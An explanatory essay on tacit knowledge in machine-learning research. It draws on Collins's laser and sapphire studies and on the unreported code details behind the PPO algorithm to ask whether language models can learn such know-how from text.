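# Tacit knowledge in machine-learning research and whether language models can learn it from text

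## Tacit knowledge and what a language model learns from text

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. Machine-learning researchers rely on a good deal of it. Suppose a researcher trains a neural network with 16-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones to save memory. After a few steps, the loss, which measures the error in the network's predictions, becomes "not a number" and the run fails. Someone who has met this before will suspect Adam, a very common algorithm for adjusting a network during training. Adam divides by a quantity that can be very close to zero, so by default it adds 0.00000001 to the divisor. In 16-bit arithmetic, that constant rounds to zero. The researcher raises it, restarts, and the network trains. In her paper she describes the network's design, the data and the results, and names the algorithm. She may not think to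 give the constant, and she will almost certainly leave out how she knew where to look.

Many people in the field think this kind of know-how is much of what separates a good researcher from a beginner. A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. Researchers leave much of their know-how out of what they publish, and how much know-how a model can have depends heavily on why they leave it out.

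### Polanyi's definition and Collins's three kinds

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the Hungarian-British philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts his example of a face. People can pick out a familiar face among a million but cannot say how. Police forces had a kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines that a witness could combine into a likeness. This conveyed the face, but only because the witness could match each drawing to the face she remembered, and she could not explain how she did that either. A researcher who glances at a loss plot and feels that something is off is in much the same position.

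In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his 2010 book on the subject, the sociologist of science Harry Collins insists that the term covers three different things. One is relational tacit knowledge, which is tacit "for no deep reason", as when somebody keeps a secret or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. Adam's constant is an example, as is much of what physicists had to learn from one another to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s, the case from which Collins started.

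Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the trained body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Machine-learning research involves little of it because the work happens on a computer. Researchers don't need a steady hand or a feel for laboratory glassware, and nearly everything they do passes through a keyboard and could in principle be recorded. The closest equivalent is probably a trained eye for loss curves.

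Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community rather than to its individual members. The blog Knowledge Problem (2010) uses an example from Collins's book to show how it differs from somatic knowledge. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, while riding it in traffic takes collective knowledge, because road users continually work out among themselves what counts as normal behaviour. In machine learning, researchers use collective knowledge to judge which comparison is fair, or how large an improvement has to be before colleagues believe it. These standards shift from year to year and nobody is in charge of them. Collins also gives the example of a master baker. Engineers can mechanise most of what a baker does, but judging how far a loaf may vary and still be good depends on an understanding the baker shares with other people.

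Collins thinks that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit. He says that nobody can do this for collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", meaning that small steps from present understanding will not get there, though he adds that some genius might prove him wrong tomorrow. He also observes that all three kinds feel the same to a person who lacks them and that they mostly occur together, which explains much of the confusion around the word. A new hire who cannot get a training run to work has no way to tell whether her colleague is withholding something, forgot to mention it, or is exercising a judgement he could not put into words.

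### Pretraining, fine-tuning, frozen models and agents

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives some text, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and gives every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across a vast body of text and code. A chat program writes an essay by repeatedly making the same kind of prediction. Nobody enters facts or rules during this procedure, and whatever the model has learned is spread through its weights.

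For machine learning, that body of text includes more than the published papers. A typical public corpus also contains code repositories with their settings files, issue threads where users of a library report failures and its maintainers answer them, question-and-answer forums, and course notes. People work out fixes like the one for the 16-bit crash in these issue threads. Know-how that is missing from papers may therefore be quite common in the corpus, and a model may well reproduce it on request.

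A language model can also learn regularities that nobody stated, much as children pick up grammar without lessons in it. To predict the number after "learning_rate =" in a settings file (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights), the model has to capture which values people tend to choose for each size of network. But training rewards any pattern that helps prediction, including the wrong one. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) retells the case of an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses very well, until researchers noticed that every horse picture in its data bore the same watermark and that the program was using the watermark. Similarly, because people copy settings files from popular tutorials, a model could learn which values are popular without learning which ones work.

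Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of good answers to questions. They then typically release it frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change while people use it. If a user explains the Adam problem to a frozen model, the explanation can shape the rest of that conversation, but the model stays the same for the next user. An agent is a language model set up to act over many steps, writing code, running it, reading the output and deciding what to try next. It can run into the 16-bit crash and find the fix by trial and error, as a person would. If its weights are frozen, the discovery lasts only as long as the session, unless the agent saves a note that a later session will load or developers train on a record of the session.

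### Unwritable, unwritten and private

Someone who says that a language model cannot do research because the important knowledge is tacit may mean that nobody can write the knowledge down, that nobody has written it down, or that somebody wrote it down and kept it inside an organisation. Collins's category of relational tacit knowledge includes the last two, since a human learner can address both by talking to someone who knows. The two cases differ for a model trained on public text, because the organisation's documents already exist and could be added to its training data.

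If nobody can write the knowledge down, training on more text will not give a language model explicit statements of it. The model can learn it only from the traces that skilled people leave, such as the settings they chose or the changes they made to their code after a bad run. Whether those traces are enough is an empirical question, and the answer will differ from skill to skill.

Know-how that nobody has bothered to write down is easy to supply, since one blog post makes it available to every model trained afterwards. An agent that can run the experiment can learn it without the post. But a model cannot recover the result of an abandoned and deleted run through prediction, because that run left no text to predict.

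Private know-how is ordinary text that outsiders cannot access. A company's code, experiment records and internal messages are as easy to learn from as any public repository, and the company can fine-tune its own model on them. An outsider's model will lack that material however capable it is. The same know-how may therefore be unavailable to a public model but already present in the internal model of the firm that holds it, so a test of the public model would give a misleading picture of what language models can learn.

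People also confuse the ability to hold knowledge one cannot state with the ability to obtain knowledge that nobody wrote down. A model might have the first ability, as in the case of the learning rates, while relying entirely on what people wrote. This distinction makes it easier to follow the disagreement among philosophers and sociologists about whether language models have tacit knowledge.

### Budding's case that models hold tacit knowledge

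Budding, a philosopher, takes her definition of tacit knowledge from Martin Davies, who in 1990 looked for something between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A program has explicit knowledge of the capital of France if it looks it up in a database entry that an engineer could open and read. Mere conformity requires only that the behaviour fit the rule, so a network that sorts cats from dogs may conform equally to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat". W. V. Quine had raised the same problem against Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the rules of grammar, asking what makes one set of rules the set they are using if several fit what they say. Davies answered that a system tacitly knows a rule if something inside it, which need not be readable, causes the behaviour in a way that matches the rule.

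Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge. The inputs and outputs must mean something, as words do. Inputs that share a meaning must go through a common mechanism, so that one inner cause lies behind every sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, instead of a separate memorised path for each. Those inputs must also share some property that steers them into that mechanism. Davies thought neural networks fail the last condition because the pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no fixed property steers the inputs. Budding replies that current models turn words into lists of numbers that are close together when the words have similar meanings, and that this closeness can steer inputs into a common mechanism. She acknowledges that this loosens Davies's condition.

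Her evidence for a common mechanism comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They corrupted the network's internal activity until it gave wrong answers, then restored it piece by piece to see which parts brought the right answer back. They then rewrote the weights in a likely location so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's responses to paraphrases of the edited sentence also changed, while unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, the model's directions for walking there went past the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had only memorised a list of sentences, editing one would not have changed its paraphrases or the walking directions.

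The evidence has weaknesses, and Budding calls it preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and some disturbed other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other places in the network worked about as well, so a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored where the edit was made. The edit may partly create the common mechanism it seems to reveal. Budding also does not address whether "knowledge" is the right word.

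Her argument, even if entirely correct, concerns only how a model holds what it has learned. The location of the Eiffel Tower is written all over the internet, so the experiment has no bearing on know-how that was never written down. A fact about a monument is also much simpler than the skill of working out why a training run has failed.

### Collins's case that they lack it

Collins grants that machines can do things but denies that they have knowledge, because they do not share people's social life. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) applies this argument to research. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors and asked whether they would follow it up. They declined, although one of them said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." They had never heard of the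 author or the journal, the journal and the paper kept citing the same few people, and the paper looked like a crank's attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn this kind of judgment through a long apprenticeship, mostly by talking in small closed groups. Language models have no access to that talk, and the field has moved on by the time its results appear in print.

Several of the physicists' reasons look learnable from text, though. Written sources show an author's track record, a journal's standing and which authors cite one another. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might happen to pick up similar criteria, but object that such statistics would rule out every radical idea from the start, whereas physicists stay somewhat alert for an unknown Einstein. They make a larger concession about speech, which is that models able to process it could in principle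 take in expert conversation. Their main worry is that no one would control whose conversation it was.

Collins and Thorne's own test is weak. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to show a goat, and the contestant doubles the chance of winning the car by switching. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne gave twenty language models a version set after an apocalypse, and all of them recommended switching. All ten people whose answers they counted raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat. But they used only one prompt, the models are now well out of date, and they had excluded four other respondents, two of them for giving no explanation. They also predict that later models will get it right because people will have discussed the puzzle in print by then, or because developers will have put the answer in by hand, which makes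 a later success hard to count as evidence against them.

A more serious difficulty for Collins and Thorne is their claim that models fail as soon as the written corpus doesn't discuss a question. Chuma and colleagues describe AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 system in which language models edit draft proofs and a computer checks every edit. Its most capable agent proved 9 of 353 open problems in the tradition of the mathematician Paul Erdős, with no written proof to copy. Collins and Thorne can accommodate this result, because they allow that machines can contribute to what they call hypernormal science, where everybody agrees on the rules and only the labour remains. Proof with an automatic checker fits that description well.

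Machine learning partly fits Collins's account. An agent can try an idea, run the code and get a number back within hours, far faster than gravitational-wave physicists ever could. This gives a model a way to obtain know-how that nobody wrote down. Deciding whether the number means anything, and whether the idea deserved the computing time, takes the kind of judgement that Collins assigns to the community. But some of that community's talk takes place in chat channels, code reviews and shared documents, so a fair part of what physicists would say aloud is probably private text in machine learning. Researchers call this kind of judgement research taste, and they have begun to test models on it by asking which ideas will work before the models see the results.

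## How laser builders and sapphire physicists passed on their skills

Tacit knowledge is hard to study because nobody can watch a skill pass from one person to another. In the early 1970s Harry Collins found a case where he could at least tell whether a skill had been passed on. Several British laboratories were copying a new type of laser, and it was clear whether a copy worked, because a working one gave out an infrared beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke.

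### Seven laboratories copy a laser

A Canadian defence laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser, in early 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. Physicists wanted to get more power from gas lasers by raising the pressure, but at high pressure the electric discharge that drives the laser tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent them across the gas instead of along it. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

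For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins traced seven British laboratories that by the summer of 1971 had built a TEA laser or were trying to, by asking at each one who else was working on one. As a check, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work. The questionnaire found three laboratories, the grant applications four and the citation search one, all already on his list. He interviewed people at all seven, usually with a tour of the apparatus, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

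Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser using only written sources, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from another that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or a staff member who moved between them. Two interviewees described trying to learn from a middleman who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself, and both attempts failed.

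Part of the explanation is ordinary secrecy. The British universities felt they were competing, and some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. One scientist told Collins that he always gave "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that people publish enough to prove they have done something but never enough to let anyone else do it.

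But the laboratories with working lasers also misunderstood their own machines. One supplied the equations for the curved shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group that tried to follow this advice could not make the electrodes at all. Another British group filed them roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. Collins reckoned that the group that got stuck could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbour.

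He explained the best-known detail, the position of the capacitor, much later in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, which stores charge and releases it into the top electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram naturally puts the capacitor on the bench and runs a lead up to the electrode, but a lead that long has too much inductance, or resistance to a sudden change in current, for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a laboratory with a working laser would build an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, because that was how it looked there. The two arrangements are the same on a circuit diagram, which shows what connects to what but not the distances.

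Collins has written that in the early days some builders copied the short lead without knowing why it mattered. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critic of his 2010 book objects that if no one knew that the length mattered, it is not clear that anyone had knowledge of it, tacit or otherwise, since they had simply copied a feature that happened to work. This seems right about the word "knowledge", but a laboratory whose laser failed because its lead was too long would still have the same problem.

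Collins acknowledges several of the study's limits. He chose a new experimental field because unwritten skill would be easy to see there, so the case probably exaggerates how much of science works this way. He also does not claim that building the laser from text is impossible. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more complex version, so a well-equipped team could get a long way by itself. The early papers were written mainly to claim priority and were poor instructions. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. One American university group set out to follow it but first phoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct, and changed the electrode material as a result. Collins did not yet know how the attempt had turned out, so his evidence leaves open how far a good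 article could have replaced a visit.

### The Moscow measurements

Collins's other case is the measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q. A sapphire crystal rings like a bell when set vibrating, and Q measures how slowly the ringing dies away. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, because these would add less noise to the signal. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but none got past about 50 million, and some Western physicists began to doubt the Russian figures.

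*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows the group at Glasgow. In the summer of 1998 the group spent a week in Moscow, and shortly afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks and tried 20 ways of hanging it, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned with another crystal in 1999. That June, after spending 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q of over 100 million, the first such result in the West.

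To measure Q, the experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and times how quickly the ringing decays. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the Q look lower than it is. The Glasgow group had been tempted to accept a result if several runs in a morning agreed, but Checkhov would go on for days, changing small things, before he believed it. He saved time by pumping out the air for only half as long as they did, keeping the best vacuum for the final measurement. He also hung the crystal on a much shorter thread and used fine Chinese silk instead of their steel piano wire.

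Braginsky's book mentions that a fatty film, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal, but no book could specify exactly how much. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that only some of them had the right kind of skin, so their notebooks include entries about switching "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

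The visits also gave the Glasgow group a reason to keep trying. Watching how carefully the Russians worked convinced them within days that the Russian results were real, although they had not seen a high reading. When Checkhov said a change would make things worse, it did. Without this trust, they might reasonably have given up after the three weeks with the bad crystal. Collins suggests that papers should report how hard a result was to get, for instance that it took 17 months and 165 runs the first time and now takes about seven. This would be just as useful in machine-learning papers, where a reader whose attempt fails on the third run usually cannot tell whether the authors needed three runs or 300.

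The visits brought thread, new habits and confidence together, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The crystals did not fully explain the results, because the Glasgow group got a similar reading from an American-grown one, and one of its members later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. It was also possible to succeed without the visits. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had matched the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire.

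### Five reasons why knowledge stays hidden

Before he settled on the categories of relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge, Collins used the sapphire case to set out five kinds of knowledge that people pass on by working together. The five kinds matter here because they differ in how much additional text would help convey them.

He calls one of them concealed knowledge, which experts leave out because they don't want to give away the tricks of the trade or because the journal has no room. More text would fix this completely, since the expert could write the tricks down. A machine-learning team that describes its network in detail but its training data in one vague sentence is concealing knowledge in this sense, whether for commercial reasons or because of a page limit.

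Mismatched salience means that the expert and the learner pay attention to different things, so the expert doesn't realise that the learner needs to hear something, and the learner doesn't know to ask. The length of Checkhov's thread was probably a case of this, or of concealment. A diagram in Braginsky's book did show a short thread, but a reader could easily take that for a simplified drawing. So text could carry such knowledge, but only if it included far more than the author thought relevant. Suppose one machine-learning team cuts off documents that are too long for its model and another splits them into pieces. Each thinks its way is obvious, so neither mentions it, and their results differ. Any code they release would show the difference, but a reader would have to notice that one line among thousands.

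Collins uses the term "ostensive knowledge" for knowledge that someone can show but not describe. Words, diagrams and photographs do not convey it. The learner has to see or feel the thing itself, as with the right amount of grease or how much care to take in tightening a clamp. More text would not have helped the Glasgow group much. Machine learning also involves ostensive knowledge, such as how jagged a loss curve can be before it means trouble. But a loss curve, unlike the feel of grease, is a list of numbers, so a researcher can publish all of it with a note at the step where she began to worry. A language model trained on many such annotated curves would get something close to a demonstration.

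Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that matters without anyone knowing it. The learner picks it up from the expert, and neither notices. The short lead was an example for some laser builders. Nobody could have explained it in a paper, but a complete enough record of the apparatus would have passed it on anyway. In machine learning, a settings file can pass on this kind of knowledge. A team might reuse a file from an earlier project, including a value that nobody has looked at in years, and that value may be the reason the model trains. Anyone who copies the file gets the benefit, and a language model that has learned to write similar files may reproduce the value too. To find out whether the value matters, somebody has to change it and run the training again.

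The last kind is uncognised knowledge, which Collins also calls uncognisable because people dispute whether anyone will ever be able to spell it out. His example is the ability to form acceptable sentences in one's native language. People do this without knowing how, and he wrote that they can learn it only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. He thought it played no part in the sapphire case, since both groups already shared the general language of science. The counterpart in machine learning would be whatever makes a newcomer's questions begin to sound sensible to her colleagues. Language models now write acceptable sentences too, and they learned to by imitation, as he said people do. Nobody can assume any longer that this kind of knowledge can't be learned from text just because no one can state it.

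### Weapons know-how when practice stops

If people have to pass on a skill by working together, it could die out when they stop. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that designing a nuclear weapon depends on knowledge held by designers as well as on equations and drawings. If design work ended and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to do something more like reinventing them than copying them.

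The history of the first bomb gives them some support. In an article for The Independent, they recall that the Manhattan Project's physicists expected the hard part to be making enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

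One difficulty for the argument is that people making a second attempt already know that the thing can be done. A physicist told Collins that the helium-neon laser takes so much patience to line up that nobody would believe it could work without already knowing that it did. The weapons laboratories have also replaced some of the lost practice with simulation. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who has studied American weapons scientists, describes them using simulations to train a new generation to look after devices it cannot test. But he also describes how a decision to use a new epoxy in an ageing weapon could send "a tremor of fear" through a design team, which suggests that the simulations had not fully restored their confidence.

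Other writers give tacit knowledge less importance. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats its erosion as one element of dismantling a weapons programme, along with materials, institutions and the way people talk about the weapons. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial that retells the sapphire dispute, goes further and calls the significance of knowledge passed on by direct contact "moot".

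For machine learning, how hard it is to reinvent a technique probably matters most. When researchers abandon a technique, the people who knew how to make it work move on, and their papers and code may not be enough to revive it. But in most cases someone can rediscover the missing steps with a computer and some patience, without several thousand staff. Very large training runs are the exception, because every attempt is expensive and few people get to practise.

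### Talking like a physicist

Collins spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists without building a detector, and found that he could discuss their work much as they did. He calls this interactional expertise, the ability to speak a specialist field's language fluently, learned by talking with its members without doing the work. He contrasts it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), by Collins and three colleagues, argues that interactional expertise is quite common, since peer reviewers, funding committees and specialist journalists all depend on it when they deal with work they don't do themselves.

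He and his colleagues tested the idea with an imitation game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machines. A judge puts open-ended questions to a full expert and to someone with only interactional expertise, and tries to tell which is which. In the best-known version, judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision, according to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). The researchers attributed this to colour-blind people having spent their whole lives among others who talk about colour.

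Collins then took the test himself. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) describes how an expert in gravitational waves set seven questions, Collins answered them, and a panel of physicists took him for an experienced member of their field. Seven written answers are limited evidence, and he later tried a more demanding test. *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that a Cardiff physicist set eight technical questions, which Collins answered along with other sociologists and physicists from outside the field. His marks compared well with those of the gravitational-wave physicists and were markedly better than those of the other groups. He also marked the answers, and his marking was much closer to the specialists' than the other groups' was. The marking result is perhaps more interesting, because it suggests that he had picked up some of the specialists'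 judgement about what makes a good answer, as well as the ability to produce one.

The idea remains disputed. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, defend it against a critique by Ribeiro and Lima, who think practice matters more than Collins allows. The tests cannot settle the disagreement because they measure only what people say, but they do show that someone can answer questions at a specialist's level without being able to do a specialist's work.

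A language model trained on text is a more extreme case than Collins. It has read far more than he has but, at the end of pretraining, has practised nothing. It also has not had conversation, which he considers essential. Physicists could correct Collins when he misunderstood something, but a model in pretraining cannot ask what an author meant. This is why he and Simon Thorne put so much weight on the talk that language models miss. He makes a similar point about people in the Physics Today interview, where he says that remote conferences work reasonably well as long as the participants already know one another, and that science depends on trust built face to face.

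If a model did acquire interactional expertise anyway, then by Collins's own account it should be able to do much of what a reviewer or a funding committee does, including judging other people's proposals, which is a large part of research taste. It still might not be able to get a training run to work. The middlemen in the laser study had all the particulars and could not pass on the skill, and a model that only answers questions is in much the same position. A high score on a test of machine-learning knowledge is therefore evidence that a model can judge research, but little evidence that it can get a training run to work.

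An agent is in a better position because it can practise by running experiments. It also learns from a more complete record than the laser builders had. Published code specifies every setting, much as a full description of a laser would give the length of every lead, whether or not its authors knew that the setting mattered.

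## The unreported code details behind the PPO algorithm

Published code can contain know-how that its authors did not put into words. The best-studied example is proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that a team at OpenAI published in 2017 along with its code. Over the next five years, other researchers found that the code did many things the paper did not describe, and that together these mattered at least as much as the paper's main idea.

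### How PPO works

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. The network, called the policy, receives a description of the current situation, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot, and gives each possible action a probability. The program draws an action according to these probabilities, and the simulator returns a new situation and a reward, for instance for moving forward. Training then raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. A second network, the value network, sets this expectation by predicting how much reward is still to come. An action's advantage is how much better it did than that prediction.

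The policy should change only a little in each update, because the advantages come from data that the old policy collected and are unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently. An earlier algorithm, TRPO (trust region policy optimization, 2015), limits the change with a complicated calculation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) replaced that calculation with a formula that needs only a few lines of code.

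For each action in the data, PPO divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one to get a ratio, r. With A for the advantage, it adjusts the weights to increase the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where "clip" turns any ratio below 0.8 into 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 into 1.2. Suppose the old policy took an action with probability 0.40, and the advantage was +2. Raising the probability to 0.48 makes the ratio 1.2 and the objective 2.4. Raising it to 0.60 makes the ratio 1.5, which would give 3.0, but the clipped term is still 2.4 and PPO takes the smaller of the two, so training gains nothing by going past 0.48. Now suppose the advantage was −2 and the probability rose to 0.60 anyway, because other examples pushed the weights that way. The two terms are −3.0 and −2.4, and PPO again takes the smaller, so the mistake counts in full.

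Schulman and colleagues tested the formula on seven simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The best version that used a penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. Readers had good reason to think that clipping made PPO work.

### Different seeds and different codebases

It was already hard to tell how good any algorithm of this type was. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other random choices. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed enough that a statistical test treated them as coming from different distributions. Of seven earlier papers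 they checked, none reported more than nine runs, and two reported only their best few runs.

Henderson and colleagues also compared three public implementations of TRPO, using the same hyperparameters and five runs each. On HalfCheetah, the original TRPO code averaged 1,939, a second implementation averaged 834, and the version in Baselines, OpenAI's public code library, averaged 205. On another robot, Hopper, the Baselines version had the highest score of the three. PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah in the same experiments, more than ten times the Baselines TRPO score and about 14% above the original TRPO code's score. The researchers did not isolate which lines of code caused the differences, though they noted that the versions trained their value networks differently.

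When they gave PPO a larger policy network and changed nothing else, its HalfCheetah score fell from 2,201 to −1,180. The policy moved about 33 times further in each update than with the small network, although clipping is supposed to keep those moves small.

### Where PPO's lead over TRPO came from

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine steps in OpenAI's PPO code that the PPO paper left out or barely mentioned and that the TRPO code lacked. Two of them change the rewards, by dividing them by a running measure of their spread and by cutting off extreme values. Two do much the same to the networks' observations. Another, value clipping, limits how far the value network's predictions can move in one update. The other four specify the networks' starting weights, specify the function between their layers, lower the learning rate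 during training, and cap the size of the gradient.

They had enough computing power to test four of the nine in every combination. Reward scaling, the starting weights and the falling learning rate each made a clear difference, and PPO needed all three to reach its best scores. They then trained PPO and TRPO with and without the code details on three simulated robots, with at least 80 training runs behind each average:

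| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the code details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

OpenAI's PPO code, which includes the unreported details, beats ordinary TRPO, which lacks them, on all three robots. When neither algorithm has the details, PPO is slightly behind on Walker2d and about 100 points ahead on Hopper and Humanoid. When both have them, PPO wins on Walker2d, the two are nearly level on Hopper, and TRPO is well ahead on Humanoid. Adding the details improved the score in all six cases, by between 9% and 76%, while switching from TRPO to PPO helped in some cases and hurt in others.

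Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice between PPO and TRPO has no significant effect when both algorithms use the code details or neither does. Their results don't quite support this, since the 224-point gap on Humanoid is far outside the margins of error. They also searched for the best set of details for TRPO but gave PPO the standard set, which favours TRPO in the comparison. The narrower claim that most of PPO's apparent lead over TRPO came from the code details holds up well on Walker2d and Hopper and somewhat less well on Humanoid.

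Engstrom and colleagues also removed clipping from PPO and retuned the other settings. This version beat the one with clipping but without the code details on all three robots. It roughly matched full PPO on Hopper and Humanoid and fell 13% short on Walker2d. Schulman and colleagues had reported a score of −0.39 without clipping, which seems to contradict this result, but the settings probably explain the difference. They kept the other hyperparameters the same when they removed clipping, whereas Engstrom and colleagues ended up with policy learning rates at most a fifth of full PPO's. Lower learning rates make smaller updates, which, like clipping, keep the new policy close to the old one.

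Clipping restrains the policy less than it appears to. At the start of each update, the new policy is identical to the old one, so every probability ratio between them is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. If that step is large, it can push a ratio well past the limit of 1.2, where the clipped term is flat and so doesn't pull it back. Engstrom and colleagues measured the ratios during training and found that the largest ones consistently exceeded the limit. Although they were studying hidden implementation details, their own first versions of PPO and TRPO had a bug, which they thank a researcher for finding.

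### A study with 250,000 trained policies

In the same year, a team at Google ran a much larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk et al., 2020). They collected more than 50 design choices from papers and popular code, and wrote a single program in which each choice was a setting. They checked that the program matched PPO's published scores with OpenAI's settings, then trained more than 250,000 policies on five simulated robots.

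The researchers first planned to pick all the settings at random, but the policies learned very little, because a single badly wrong value can stop a run from learning. They therefore varied one group of related settings at a time and kept the rest close to OpenAI's values. So the experiment that explained OpenAI's choices had to start from them. A beginner who had the paper but not the code would also have to guess the settings, though their guesses would be better than random.

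The researchers were most surprised by the effect of the starting weights in the policy network's last layer, which reinforcement-learning papers rarely mention. Making these weights smaller alone raised the score on Humanoid by 66%, and they recommend making them 100 times smaller. They also found that PPO's clipped objective beat five alternatives on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth. The alternatives did not include TRPO, so this result is compatible with the finding that clipping was not the main source of PPO's lead over TRPO.

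### Thirty-seven details in print

Someone who wanted to write PPO from scratch still had to work through the code. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, a 2022 ICLR Blog Track post by Costa Huang and several co-authors, opens with the story of a student trying to do this. Using only the PPO paper, he gets the algorithm to balance a pole, but he can't get it to work on Atari games or robots. The unofficial versions he finds online all differ, and he cannot read the official code because it uses an outdated programming framework. He reads the two studies from 2020, but they are about robots and don't show how the pieces fit together.

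"The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization" links each detail to the line of code that implements it. Thirteen details apply to any task, nine are for Atari games, nine are for robots, and the remaining six cover networks with memory and games that need several actions at once. The post's authors first had to decide which code to study, because OpenAI had revised its version several times. The PPO paper reported a score of 275 on the Atari game Breakout, OpenAI's benchmark of a 2018 revision gave 114, and the post's authors got 409 from the last revision, dated January 2020.

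Some details were hard to find even with the code. The code for the starting weights was in a file that belonged to a different algorithm. The number of simulators running in parallel affects the result, but by default the program used as many as the computer had processors, so two people could run identical code on different machines and train differently. Another step presses the fire button at the start of Atari games that wait for it. "The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization" reports finding no paper that described this step, and says that nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knew where it came from.

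The constant in Adam that causes the 16-bit crash is also on the list. OpenAI's PPO code sets it to 0.00001, a thousand times the default in the PyTorch library. The paper does not mention this, and users could not change the value without editing the code. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried different values and found no difference, so this detail matters mainly to anyone copying the original exactly.

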